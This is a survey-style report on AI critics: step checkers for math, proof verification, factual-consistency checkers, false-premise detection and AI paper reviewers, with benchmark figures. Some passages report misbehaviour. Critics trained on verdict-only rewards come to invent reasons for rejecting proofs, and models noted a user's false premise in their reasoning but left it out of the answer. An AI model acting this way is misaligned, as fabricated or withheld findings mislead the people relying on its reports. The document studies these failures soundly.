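Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge put the first error in the same place. This kept about 40% of the data, and a critic trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter for the two models they released, which averaged 73.5 and 78.3 over the four collections, compared with 56.5 for the critic trained on human labels.

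The weaknesses of rollout labels had been easy to overlook because developers commonly judged critics by how often they picked a solution with the right final answer. When choosing among eight solutions, critics trained on the new rollout labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for those trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for those trained on human labels. This is the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a critic, gave 66.2%. The test does not penalize a critic for approving a flawed solution with a right answer. Several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were mostly judging the answer.

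Jia and colleagues train a step checker from final answers alone, without rollouts. At each point in a solution, their critic estimates the probability p that the solution so far contains an error. A weighted average combines these estimates into one verdict, with weights proportional to e^(p/α), where α controls how much the highest estimates dominate. When they used only the highest probability instead, the critic learned to give meaningful scores only at the last step. The weighted average avoids this problem, but a solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step is still labeled correct in the training data.

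Reinforcement learning can train critics that write out their objections. The critic writes several critiques of a proof, and training makes critiques whose verdict matches a known label more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a critique that rejects a flawed proof for an invented reason gets the same reward as one that finds the real error. The critic's verdicts can then become more accurate while it still reports problems that do not exist.

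### Flawed steps behind right answers

Solutions to hard problems often contain wrong steps even when the final answer is right. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, experts found an error in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. A critic that flagged these errors would appear to flag too much if it were scored against an answer key.

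Zhang and colleagues tested critics on these cases. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, their model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the error in 1.2%, and the one trained on human labels located it in 28.2%. Their released models located it in 56.0% and 64.5%. The 1.2% is roughly what one would expect, since rollouts label a step as correct whenever the right answer can still be reached from it.

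*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) looks for flawed steps behind correct answers to engineering problems. Its 150 templates generate each problem together with its full derivation, so every intermediate value is known. A program recomputes each calculation it can read from the printed numbers. A language model, given the correct derivation, then judges the steps that the program did not flag. In 300 responses that domain experts had reviewed step by step, the two checks together found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts marked inside correct answers.

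An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags raised by the arithmetic check, a precision of 90.5%. Among eleven recent models, the share of correct answers with at least one flag ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 14.3%. These shares do not rank the models fairly, because a model that shows more arithmetic gives the program more to check.

Recomputing the numbers is a proper structural check for a sum, but it leaves most of the reasoning in a longer solution unexamined. It finds slips in calculation but not mistakes of principle. For example, a solution might state that pressure is force times area, then divide the force by the area and get the right number. Gull and colleagues inserted 60 misstated rules of this general kind into solutions with correct answers. Their programmed checks flagged none of them, and four language-model judges called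 at most about a third of them errors.

### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

Many proofs have no final answer to compare with an answer key. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but translating a proof into that language takes a lot of work. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore ask language models to check proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They run several checks on each proof and reject it if any check finds an error.

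Suppose a single check catches 60% of flawed proofs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and a proof is rejected if any check flags it. If the checks are independent, all n miss a flawed proof with probability 0.4ⁿ, so the combined recall is 1 − 0.4ⁿ. The false-alarm rate is likewise 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table uses these invented figures to compare this rule with a majority vote among five checks.

| Rule | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs wrongly flagged | Precision if 10% of proofs are flawed |
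|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Any of five checks | 99% | 23% | 33% |
| At least three of five | 68% | 0.1% | 98% |

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote made almost no difference, although it improves both rates in the figures above, while the any-flag rule improved steadily as they added checks. This is probably because real checks are not independent. Repeated checks by one model share its gaps in knowledge and its habits of reading, and some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of the flawed proofs contain an obvious error, which each check catches 95% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which each check catches 25% of the time. The average is still 60%. With five checks, the any-flag rule catches 88% of the flawed proofs and a majority vote catches 55%. The majority vote does worse than a single check because it makes the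 critic even less likely to report an error that most checks miss.

False alarms also overlap, which helps the any-flag rule. On a set of 300 proofs, a single check by GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, wrongly flagged 7.7% of those labelled sound. If false alarms were independent, twelve checks would reject 62% of the sound proofs, and the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound proofs could be no higher than 0.55. In practice, twelve checks scored 0.87, which is possible only if at least 77% of the sound proofs passed, so many of the false alarms must have fallen on the same proofs.

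Repeating the whole check uses many tokens, so Huang and colleagues also developed a progressive version. It checks the entire proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it needs at most seven checks. The model is instructed to ignore small, easily repaired mistakes and reject a proof only for a critical one. On 1,000 proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), progressive checking raised GPT-5-mini's recall from about 66% to 82%, and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%. On the smaller set, it scored 0.85, nearly as much as twelve full checks, with about a fifth of the tokens. For a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.79.

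### When the critic is right and the label is wrong

Some of the extra false alarms had caught real errors. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that human graders had marked as fully correct but the progressive method rejected. They call these rejections false negatives, but this report counts them as false positives relative to the graders' labels. The table shows what they found.

| Critic | Proofs examined | Unfounded objection | Minor error | Critical error |
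|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Across the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 rejected proofs contained a critical error that the graders had missed, 15 contained only minor errors, and 8 were rejected on unfounded objections. For GPT-5 alone, the share with critical errors was just short of a majority. Whether the minor errors count as false positives depends on the standard, but the critics had been told to let such errors pass. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the graders' labels were nearly always right, so an apparent false positive from a weak critic is still usually a real one.

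If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, about half of its measured false-alarm rate of 15% comes from wrong labels, and the true rate is nearer 8%. This is a rough estimate. The researchers, who had a stake in the method, reviewed proofs where the critic objected and the label did not, so the review could only improve the critic's record. They did not look in the same way for errors that both had missed, and finding any would have lowered the critic's measured recall. They also cite the review to support using GPT-5 to label another of their test sets, which introduces GPT-5's own mistakes into those labels.

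Researchers can test a critic without these labels by seeing whether its objections help a model write better proofs. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview attempt the six problems of the 2025 IMO and revise its proofs in response to the objections, then graded the final versions themselves. The model scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve full checks and 22 with the progressive method. Its score on one problem fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking, and in a separate experiment the researchers saw some correct solutions changed into wrong ones. Six problems are too few to compare the methods closely, but the lost points suggest that a wrong flag can make a proof worse when a model acts on it.

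### Checking whether a reported problem exists

A critic's flags can also be checked before anyone acts on them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs and verifies them. A second verifier reads the first one's critique and judges whether the problems it reports are real, which the paper calls meta-verification. According to the paper, this "largely" reduces invented problems. It addresses the weakness of rewarding verdicts alone, because a critique has to give a genuine reason for rejecting a proof. The second verifier should also have the easier job, since it checks a specific claim about a specific step instead of searching the whole proof.

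This kind of check would combine well with the any-flag rule. In the invented example, suppose the second verifier rejects 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. Each check then catches 54% of flawed proofs and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Five independent checks would catch 98% and wrongly flag 5%, compared with 99% and 23% without the second verifier. The gain would be smaller if both verifiers tended to misread the same steps. A second verifier also can't catch errors that the first checks missed, so a system still needs many first checks. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2 runs 64 of these on each candidate proof, and that a single Olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls.

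DeepSeek also uses this extra computation for training. It labels new, increasingly hard-to-check proofs by verifying them repeatedly, then trains the verifier on those labels without further human annotation. It also rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting a final version. Automatic labelling avoids the main expense of human step labels, but if every check misses the same error, the flawed proof enters the training data as sound, and the next verifier learns to accept the error.

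## Checking claims and premises against a source

To judge a summary of a news report, a critic needs the report itself, whereas a mathematical proof contains nearly everything the critic needs. A factual-consistency checker is a critic that reads a text and its source and decides whether the source supports the text's claims. Developers use these checkers on summaries, chatbot answers based on retrieved documents, and citations in research papers. The checker has to find the relevant part of the source and decide how to treat claims that the source doesn't mention.

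### Checking one claim at a time

Most current checkers follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Split the text into short claims that each state one thing.
2. Find the passages in the source most likely to bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether these passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score or a flag for the whole text.

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a well-known version of this procedure. It splits a long answer into "atomic facts" and reports the share that a chosen source supports, so an answer with 18 supported facts out of 20 scores 90%. The score ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by stating less. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that the score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never conflicts with itself. For the third step, *MiniCheck*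 (2024) trained a model with only 770 million parameters on examples with realistic errors, written by GPT-4. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

Each step can go wrong. Splitting a text can separate a claim from the words that give it meaning. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found benchmark statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. When they had a language model read the statements without their documents, it rejected about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable, though they had made this filter deliberately strict. In the second step, retrieval, the most common failure listed in *R2VC* (2026) is fetching a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. The checker may also find the right passage and misjudge it. Seo and colleagues examined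 68 clear mistakes by language models and found that 47% came from missing a detail in the statement and 37% from misreading the evidence.

The rule for combining verdicts also affects which errors are caught. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses a common method for long documents, which scores each summary sentence against several source passages, keeps the sentence's highest score and averages these scores across the summary. Taking the highest score is reasonable because one supporting passage is usually enough, but a contradiction elsewhere in the source won't lower it. Averaging can also hide an isolated error, since nine sentences that score 1 and one that scores 0 average 0.9.

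*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) instead flags the whole response if the checker is confident that the source contradicts any single claim. As with rejecting a proof after any objection, the drawback is that a longer response gives the checker more chances to raise a false flag.

### Why shared words are a poor guide

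Suppose the source states, "The council sued the builder after the roof leaked." The table compares it with three made-up sentences, the last of which is true. ROUGE-L, an older measure of word overlap, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It then calculates what fraction of each text those words make up and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions.

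| Sentence to check | Relation to the source | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The builder sued the council after the roof leaked. | Contradicted | 0.78 |
| The local authority took the construction firm to court after water came through the ceiling. | Supported | 0.33 |
| The builder was founded in 1987. | Not addressed | 0.27 |

The first sentence reverses who sued whom but keeps every word of the source, while the faithful paraphrase shares only "the" and "after" with it. Any word-overlap cut-off low enough to pass the paraphrase also passes the reversal. A structural check would identify who sued whom in each sentence and compare the results. Entailment models, trained to judge whether one text implies another, are meant to do something like this.

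Checkers of this kind still react to wording. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit summaries in seven ways that should have kept them accurate, such as replacing words with synonyms, simplifying sentences or turning statements into equivalent negations. They then scored the original and edited versions with six checkers, and the scores from all six changed to some extent. Scores from a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck changed least, but it did worse on the negations, especially in summaries of court judgments. AlignScore, another trained checker, gave much lower scores to legal summaries when they were paraphrased. The experiment measured changes in score, so it doesn't show how many faithful summaries a checker would wrongly flag at a given cut-off. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some summaries. The researchers checked for this with an entailment model, which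 may have similar weaknesses to the checkers under test.

### Unsupported claims that are true

The builder's founding year shows why a checker needs a clear definition of an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is wrong if it makes any claim that the reference text doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is wrong only if the reference contradicts a claim or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. The reversed lawsuit is an error under both standards, but the true statement about 1987 is an error only under the first.

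Valjakka and colleagues tested how much this matters on 900 answers that three small models gave to general-knowledge questions. One person labelled each answer for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the short reference answer wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well. The researchers ran automatic checkers on the same answers, giving the language models one prompt for each standard. The table adds up their counts for the 401 wrong and 499 correct answers.

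| Checker | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 49% | 13% |
| Entailment model | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 12% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 14% | 11% |

ROUGE-L missed about half the errors, even though the researchers had tuned its cut-off on part of the human labels. The entailment model flagged nearly everything. GPT-5.4 applied the faithfulness prompt strictly, while Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much the same under either prompt. A developer therefore can't assume two capable models will follow an instruction the same way.

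A further experiment tested whether true additions to the answers caused the false positives. When the researchers removed these additions from answers that a judge had assessed under the faithfulness prompt, the judge's false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Removing them eliminated 45 false positives and introduced four new ones. The researchers also varied the length and structure of the prompts separately from the standard for judging answers, and only changing the standard made a clear difference.

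Changing the prompt did not help every model. The small Llama-3-8B missed 65% of the errors under the correctness prompt, compared with 27% under the faithfulness prompt, although it had applied the rule correctly to simple test cases. Factual correctness is also the wrong standard for some uses. For example, a hospital that wants answers drawn only from its own guidelines may want every unsupported claim flagged, including the true ones.

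### An audit of 606 flags

These tests supplied the reference text, but a complete checker also has to find its own evidence. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited every first-round flag from one such system. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and checked each one against five passages retrieved from European guidelines. The researchers ran four retrieval methods three times each, which produced 606 first-round flags.

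| Finding of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The guidelines contradicted the claim | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim and the guidelines did not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

The checker's precision was therefore 47%, or 53% if claims from another version of the guidelines count as errors, as they probably would for a doctor who needs the current one. Precision ranged from 45% to 51% across the retrieval methods. The best method stored each recommendation separately and searched only the part of the guidelines that the question came from, which wouldn't be known for an ordinary question.

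A doctor looked for missed errors by reviewing 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Masimov and colleagues estimate from this review that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). For example, the checker had accepted a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Even at this low rate, about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong, more than the 284 errors the checker caught. Its recall would be roughly 39%, with a range of 23% to 75% based on the confidence interval.

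With each retrieval method, three runs together caught 71% to 80% of the 59 distinct errors the audit confirmed, about twice as many as a single run. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the errors a single run didn't catch may not have been in its answer.

The system also rewrote the claims it flagged, and 15 of the 75 distinct correct claims it flagged ended up as errors. The paper reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure counts only claims the checker still objected to at the end. If 3.2% of the claims the checker accepted were wrong, there would be about one undetected error for every four answers.

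### Errors in the benchmarks

Seo and colleagues examined the labels in 14 benchmarks, most of them already part of a standard test collection. They had four language models judge 1,749 statements, each paired with a document and labeled for whether the document supports it. Two people then examined the 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and three automatic judges approved its reasoning. The label was wrong in 117 of these cases, and another 159 were ambiguous. Only 68, or 20%, were clear mistakes by the model.

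The ambiguous cases often depended on how much outside knowledge a reader could use. One statement could be verified only by someone who knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Other cases involved rounding, such as a statement that gives 1,000 where the document gives 1,000.3. Whether these are errors is a matter of judgment, and the benchmarks may differ in how they label them.

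Wrong and ambiguous labels together made up about 16% of the set. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. They also examined only cases where a model's answer differed from the label, so they would have missed errors that the models shared with the original annotators.

After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second among the checkers, just ahead of OpenAI's o1, to fifth. In the cleaned set, MiniCheck was weak on CoverBench, which requires combining several facts or reading data such as financial tables. It scored 59 out of 100, compared with 75 for o1 when given nine worked examples. Both models are now old, but the gap suggests that a small checker can judge simple claims well and still have trouble with claims that require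 several steps.

Many of the wrong labels were too strict. In one set of news summaries, the number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the review. Labels in other benchmarks are too lenient. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent with their sources, using a language model to suggest possible errors, and found inconsistencies in 128. Under the original labels, correctly flagging those summaries would have counted as 128 false positives.

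In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues had people settle disagreements between benchmark labels and two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. These figures may favour the models, because the reviewers could read the models' explanations, and the models' own verdicts counted as votes when the reviewers could not agree. But the reviewers did not simply defer to the models, since they sided with GPT-5 Mini in only 1 of 12 cases from the first dataset and 3 of 10 from the second when it alone disagreed with the label.

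### False premises in a user's request

A request can also contain a claim that conflicts with a source. In one example from RPCBench, Chen and colleagues' test of recommendation requests, a user asks for somewhere to have brunch "since they are closed on Sundays", referring to a restaurant that the supplied data lists as open on Sundays. The model has to detect the mistake without being asked to look for one. All the requests are in English and ask for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products or books, so the results may not apply to other kinds of question.

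Eleven general-purpose models answered 400 pairs of requests, each pair made up of a clean version and one corrupted with a false premise. They caught 49.45% of the false premises but objected to only 0.55% of the clean requests. A model that tended to object to requests in general, or that reacted to something both versions shared, would object to both about equally often. In 2,158 of the 2,176 detections, the same model had accepted the clean version, so a general tendency to object could explain at most the other 18.

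The pairs do not show that the models always compared the request with the data. One corrupted request asks which product is in a two-hour flash sale at a nearby shop, and a model could tell from the wording alone that a catalogue won't contain the answer. False premises may be rare in ordinary use. If only 1% of requests had one, just over half of the objections would be wrong even at these rates.

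The models missed about half of the false premises, and the share varied widely by type. The next table gives average detection rates over all 4,623 corrupted requests in the benchmark. Three language models judged whether each response had identified the problem, and human reviewers agreed with their combined verdict in 95% of 500 sampled cases.

| Problem with the request | Example | Detected |
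|---|---|---|
| Leaves out necessary information | Asks for a weight bench for "heavy lifting" without giving a weight | 10.0% |
| Contradicts itself or the data | Claims that an open restaurant is closed | 62.9% |
| Needs information the data lacks | Asks about a flash sale at a local shop | 76.8% |
| Asks for something the system can't or shouldn't do | Asks it to schedule a delivery | 67.2% |

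Some of the apparent misses may be reasonable answers. In the weight-bench example, the catalogue lists a limit of 600 pounds for one bench and no limit for the other. Recommending the first seems sensible, but the benchmark counts an answer as correct only if the model objects that the user hasn't given a weight. The 10% detection rate is therefore partly due to a strict standard for when a recommender should ask for more information.

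In many other cases, the models identified the problem in their reasoning but did not mention it in the answer. Chen and colleagues examined 31,172 responses from seven models whose reasoning they could read. In 6,625 of them, the models identified the false premise only in their reasoning. These were about half of all the misses in these responses. The gap was widest when information was missing. The models recognized this in their reasoning in about 41% of cases, but did not say so in the answer in 73% of those. *MMPCBench* found a similar gap for flawed inputs with text and images. A likely reason is that the user asked for a recommendation, not a check of the request, so the models filled in the missing detail.

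Irrelevant details also made the task harder. For 400 of the requests, the researchers removed details unrelated to the false premise and ran the models again. A combined score for detecting the problem, explaining it and responding suitably rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

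## AI reviewers of scientific papers

A scientific paper can contain all the kinds of error covered so far, including wrong sums, invalid steps in a proof and claims that a cited source does not support. An AI reviewer is a critic that reads a whole paper and writes a report on its weaknesses, as a referee does for a journal. Most of the evidence it needs is in the paper, but some is in the works the paper cites. A paper contains far more statements than a reviewer can check carefully, so the critic has to choose which ones to check.

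### An experiment with 357 inserted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. All were preprints posted after the models' training data ended. A language model inserted four types of error: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, wrong mathematics, and general issues such as a contradiction between two sections. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360.

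Each paper had an unaltered copy for measuring false positives and three altered copies, each with one error of each of the four types. In one subtle error, the abstract gives the upper end of a range of ratios as 0.35, while the body still gives 0.34. In a blatant one, the abstract claims results for 140 dwarf galaxies, although the paper lists only 14.

Six of the reviewers were single language models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each used as two reviewers, one with a one-sentence prompt that asked for a referee's report and one with a structured prompt of nearly 6,000 words on what to check and how. Two more reviewers used the same two prompts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies and has separate modules for each type of error. The last three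 were publicly available: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose design is undisclosed, and two small open models, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector.

Three other language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read every review and voted on whether it had identified each inserted error. The table gives the percentage of errors that each reviewer found.

| Reviewer | Citations (astro.) | Numbers (astro.) | Mathematics (astro.) | General (astro.) | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
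|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5, structured | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, structured | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
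| Claude Code, one sentence | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Claude Code, structured | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 73.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 40.7 | not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0.0 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The figure for each error type is based on about 45 errors, so its margin of error is often more than ten percentage points. The panel of model judges seems reliable for this task, because the judges only had to look for a known error in a review. One researcher made 132 of the same decisions, all for one astrophysics paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The panel's rates may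 therefore be a little too high, though one paper is too few to tell by how much.

### The model and the prompt

With the same one-sentence prompt, the best of the three models found about five times as many astrophysics errors as the worst. Most of the difference came from errors in numbers and mathematics. The structured prompt helped Gemini and Claude considerably in both astrophysics and machine learning, but it helped GPT-5.5 only in machine learning.

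Zubeldia and colleagues also wrote a 471-word prompt without the detailed instructions, which names the four kinds of error to look for and gives brief examples. This prompt produced most of the improvement. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked to find errors. A referee's report also covers novelty, presentation and related work, so a model that imitates one may never check the arithmetic.

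GPT-5.5 with the short checklist found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 76.1% in machine learning papers. Skepthical, a more elaborate system, found 70.6% and 76.7%, which is not significantly more. This weakens the case for the more elaborate system, which also cost $2.41 per paper and took about 24 minutes. A single model with the long structured prompt cost $0.55 on average and took about two minutes.

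### Which errors reviewers miss

The next table shows how detection changed with severity. It averages over all the reviewers except the two small open models.

| Type of error | Astro., subtle | Astro., clear | Astro., blatant | ML, subtle | ML, clear | ML, blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
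| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Blatant errors were the easiest to find in every row, but clear errors were not always easier to find than subtle ones. The subtle general issues were typos and similar slips, such as "negligible affect", while the clear ones included a methods section that contradicts the results. A reviewer can therefore get credit for catching a typo while missing a contradiction. Other subtle errors may have been almost impossible to find. One edit lowered a count of 47,279 galaxies by ten. The researchers say this conflicts with the abstract's total of about 290,000, but that figure is far too rough to reveal the change.

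These grades mix how noticeable an error is with how much it matters. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark that also controls the severity of its inserted errors, is designed to measure importance more directly. It maps how a paper's statements depend on each other and classifies each error by its effect on the paper's validity.

How many errors a reviewer finds also depends on which ones the researchers keep in the test. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that its first inserted errors were too basic, because ordinary language models found them immediately. Xi and colleagues had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors that undermine the main claims of machine-learning papers, then discarded any error that the model that inserted it judged too easy or could find in a fresh attempt. Only 7% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's passed these filters. The final benchmark has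 713 altered copies of papers, each with one error. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model.

GPT 5 did best of five models on this benchmark, but it pointed to the passage with the inserted error in only 39.1% of the copies when it could return ten excerpts, and in 19.2% when only its top three counted. The researchers chose hard errors, so these scores don't estimate how often a model would miss an ordinary mistake. The benchmark also doesn't measure false positives. A reader who checked all ten excerpts would often read nine without the inserted error to find one with it.

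### Does training on reviews teach a model to find errors?

OpenReviewer-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 79,000 reviews from two machine-learning conferences, found 1.1% of the inserted errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues describe it and the 14-billion-parameter PaperAudit-Bench detector as small models fine-tuned on review data. Both missed nearly all the errors, even the blatant ones, and had the highest shares of wrong flags among the reviewers tested.

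One plausible reason imitating reviews would not help is that human reviewers overlook many errors, so a model trained to reproduce their reviews learns to overlook them too. Another is that when a review does mention an error, training rewards the model for writing the same comment whether or not it has done the calculation behind it. The model could then learn what reviewers usually complain about without learning to check a paper.

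The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two models are also much smaller than the others. A fair test would compare each model before and after its extra training. Imitation is also a less convincing explanation for the PaperAudit-Bench detector's result. PaperAudit-Bench is a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, and *Tampered ML* (2026) describes its task as structured error detection in long machine-learning papers, so its detector was presumably meant to find errors. Yet it did hardly better than OpenReviewer-8B.

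### What code and retrieval add

Claude Opus 4.7 ran with the same structured prompt on its own and inside Claude Code, so the difference in results shows the effect of Claude Code's tools. In astrophysics, the tools raised detection of errors in numbers from 79.1% to 91.1% and of errors in mathematics from 55.0% to 71.4%. The agent wrote Python scripts to check calculations, a kind of structural check that the small models in the addition experiment failed to make. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations, the tools made no significant difference.

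The agent used its tools only when the prompt explained how to check a paper. With the structured prompt, it wrote 21 scripts in total for the astrophysics papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote none for those papers, and it found fewer errors in both fields than Claude did without tools.

Skepthical requires checks of a paper's numbers and citations. Two models from different companies list numerical statements to check, and the system keeps only those that both list. Another model then rereads each passage to confirm the number, and a fixed program does the arithmetic. For citations, the system selects important claims that rest on other papers, downloads those papers and has a model judge each claim from the downloaded text alone.

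This enforced retrieval appears to explain much of Skepthical's advantage on astrophysics citations, where it found 46.7% of the errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did, according to its logs. A model that judges a citation from memory can easily accept a plausible mistake. One blatant error, for example, turned an upper limit on the energy of certain cosmic rays into a lower limit.

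Retrieval doesn't explain the whole advantage. Skepthical found 21 of the 45 citation errors, but only 11 appear in the part of its reviews that reports checks against cited papers. Most of the other 10 appear in parts written by models that had read only the paper under review. The citation module missed errors mainly because it never selected the relevant claim for checking. It checks about one claim per 10,000 characters, up to ten claims, plus up to three more that look suspicious.

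In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, while Claude and GPT-5.5 each found 57.8% with the structured prompt and no access to the cited papers. Zubeldia and colleagues give two reasons why the single models did better here than in astrophysics. First, a reader who knew the field could spot 14 of the 45 errors without opening the source, compared with 4 in astrophysics. For example, a paper might credit a famous method to the wrong work. Second, the models seem to know the machine-learning literature better. The researchers estimate that the different mix of errors explains about a quarter of the improvement, but the estimate is rough because Claude sorted the errors into these groups in one pass.

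Different reviewers also tended to find different errors. On citations and numbers in astrophysics, there was almost no correlation between the errors Skepthical found and those Claude Code found. Combining reviewers should therefore raise recall. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* supports this, reporting surprisingly little correlation between the errors different language models caught among 100 planted in ten psychology papers. Making good test errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. To notice a deletion, the critic has to know what the paper should have contained, because nothing left on the page looks wrong. The study didn't measure false positives, which would also add up when reviewers are combined.

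### Where the false positives come from

Zubeldia and colleagues measured what share of each system's flags on the unaltered papers were wrong, using different judges for each type of flag. The share was below 9% in astrophysics for every system except the two small open models, and below 10% in machine learning for six of the nine systems tested. Skepthical's share was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

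Across the larger systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The mathematical flags made up half of all false positives in both fields. Part of the gap may exist because a complaint that a paper overstates its results is harder to refute than an objection that an equation has the wrong sign.

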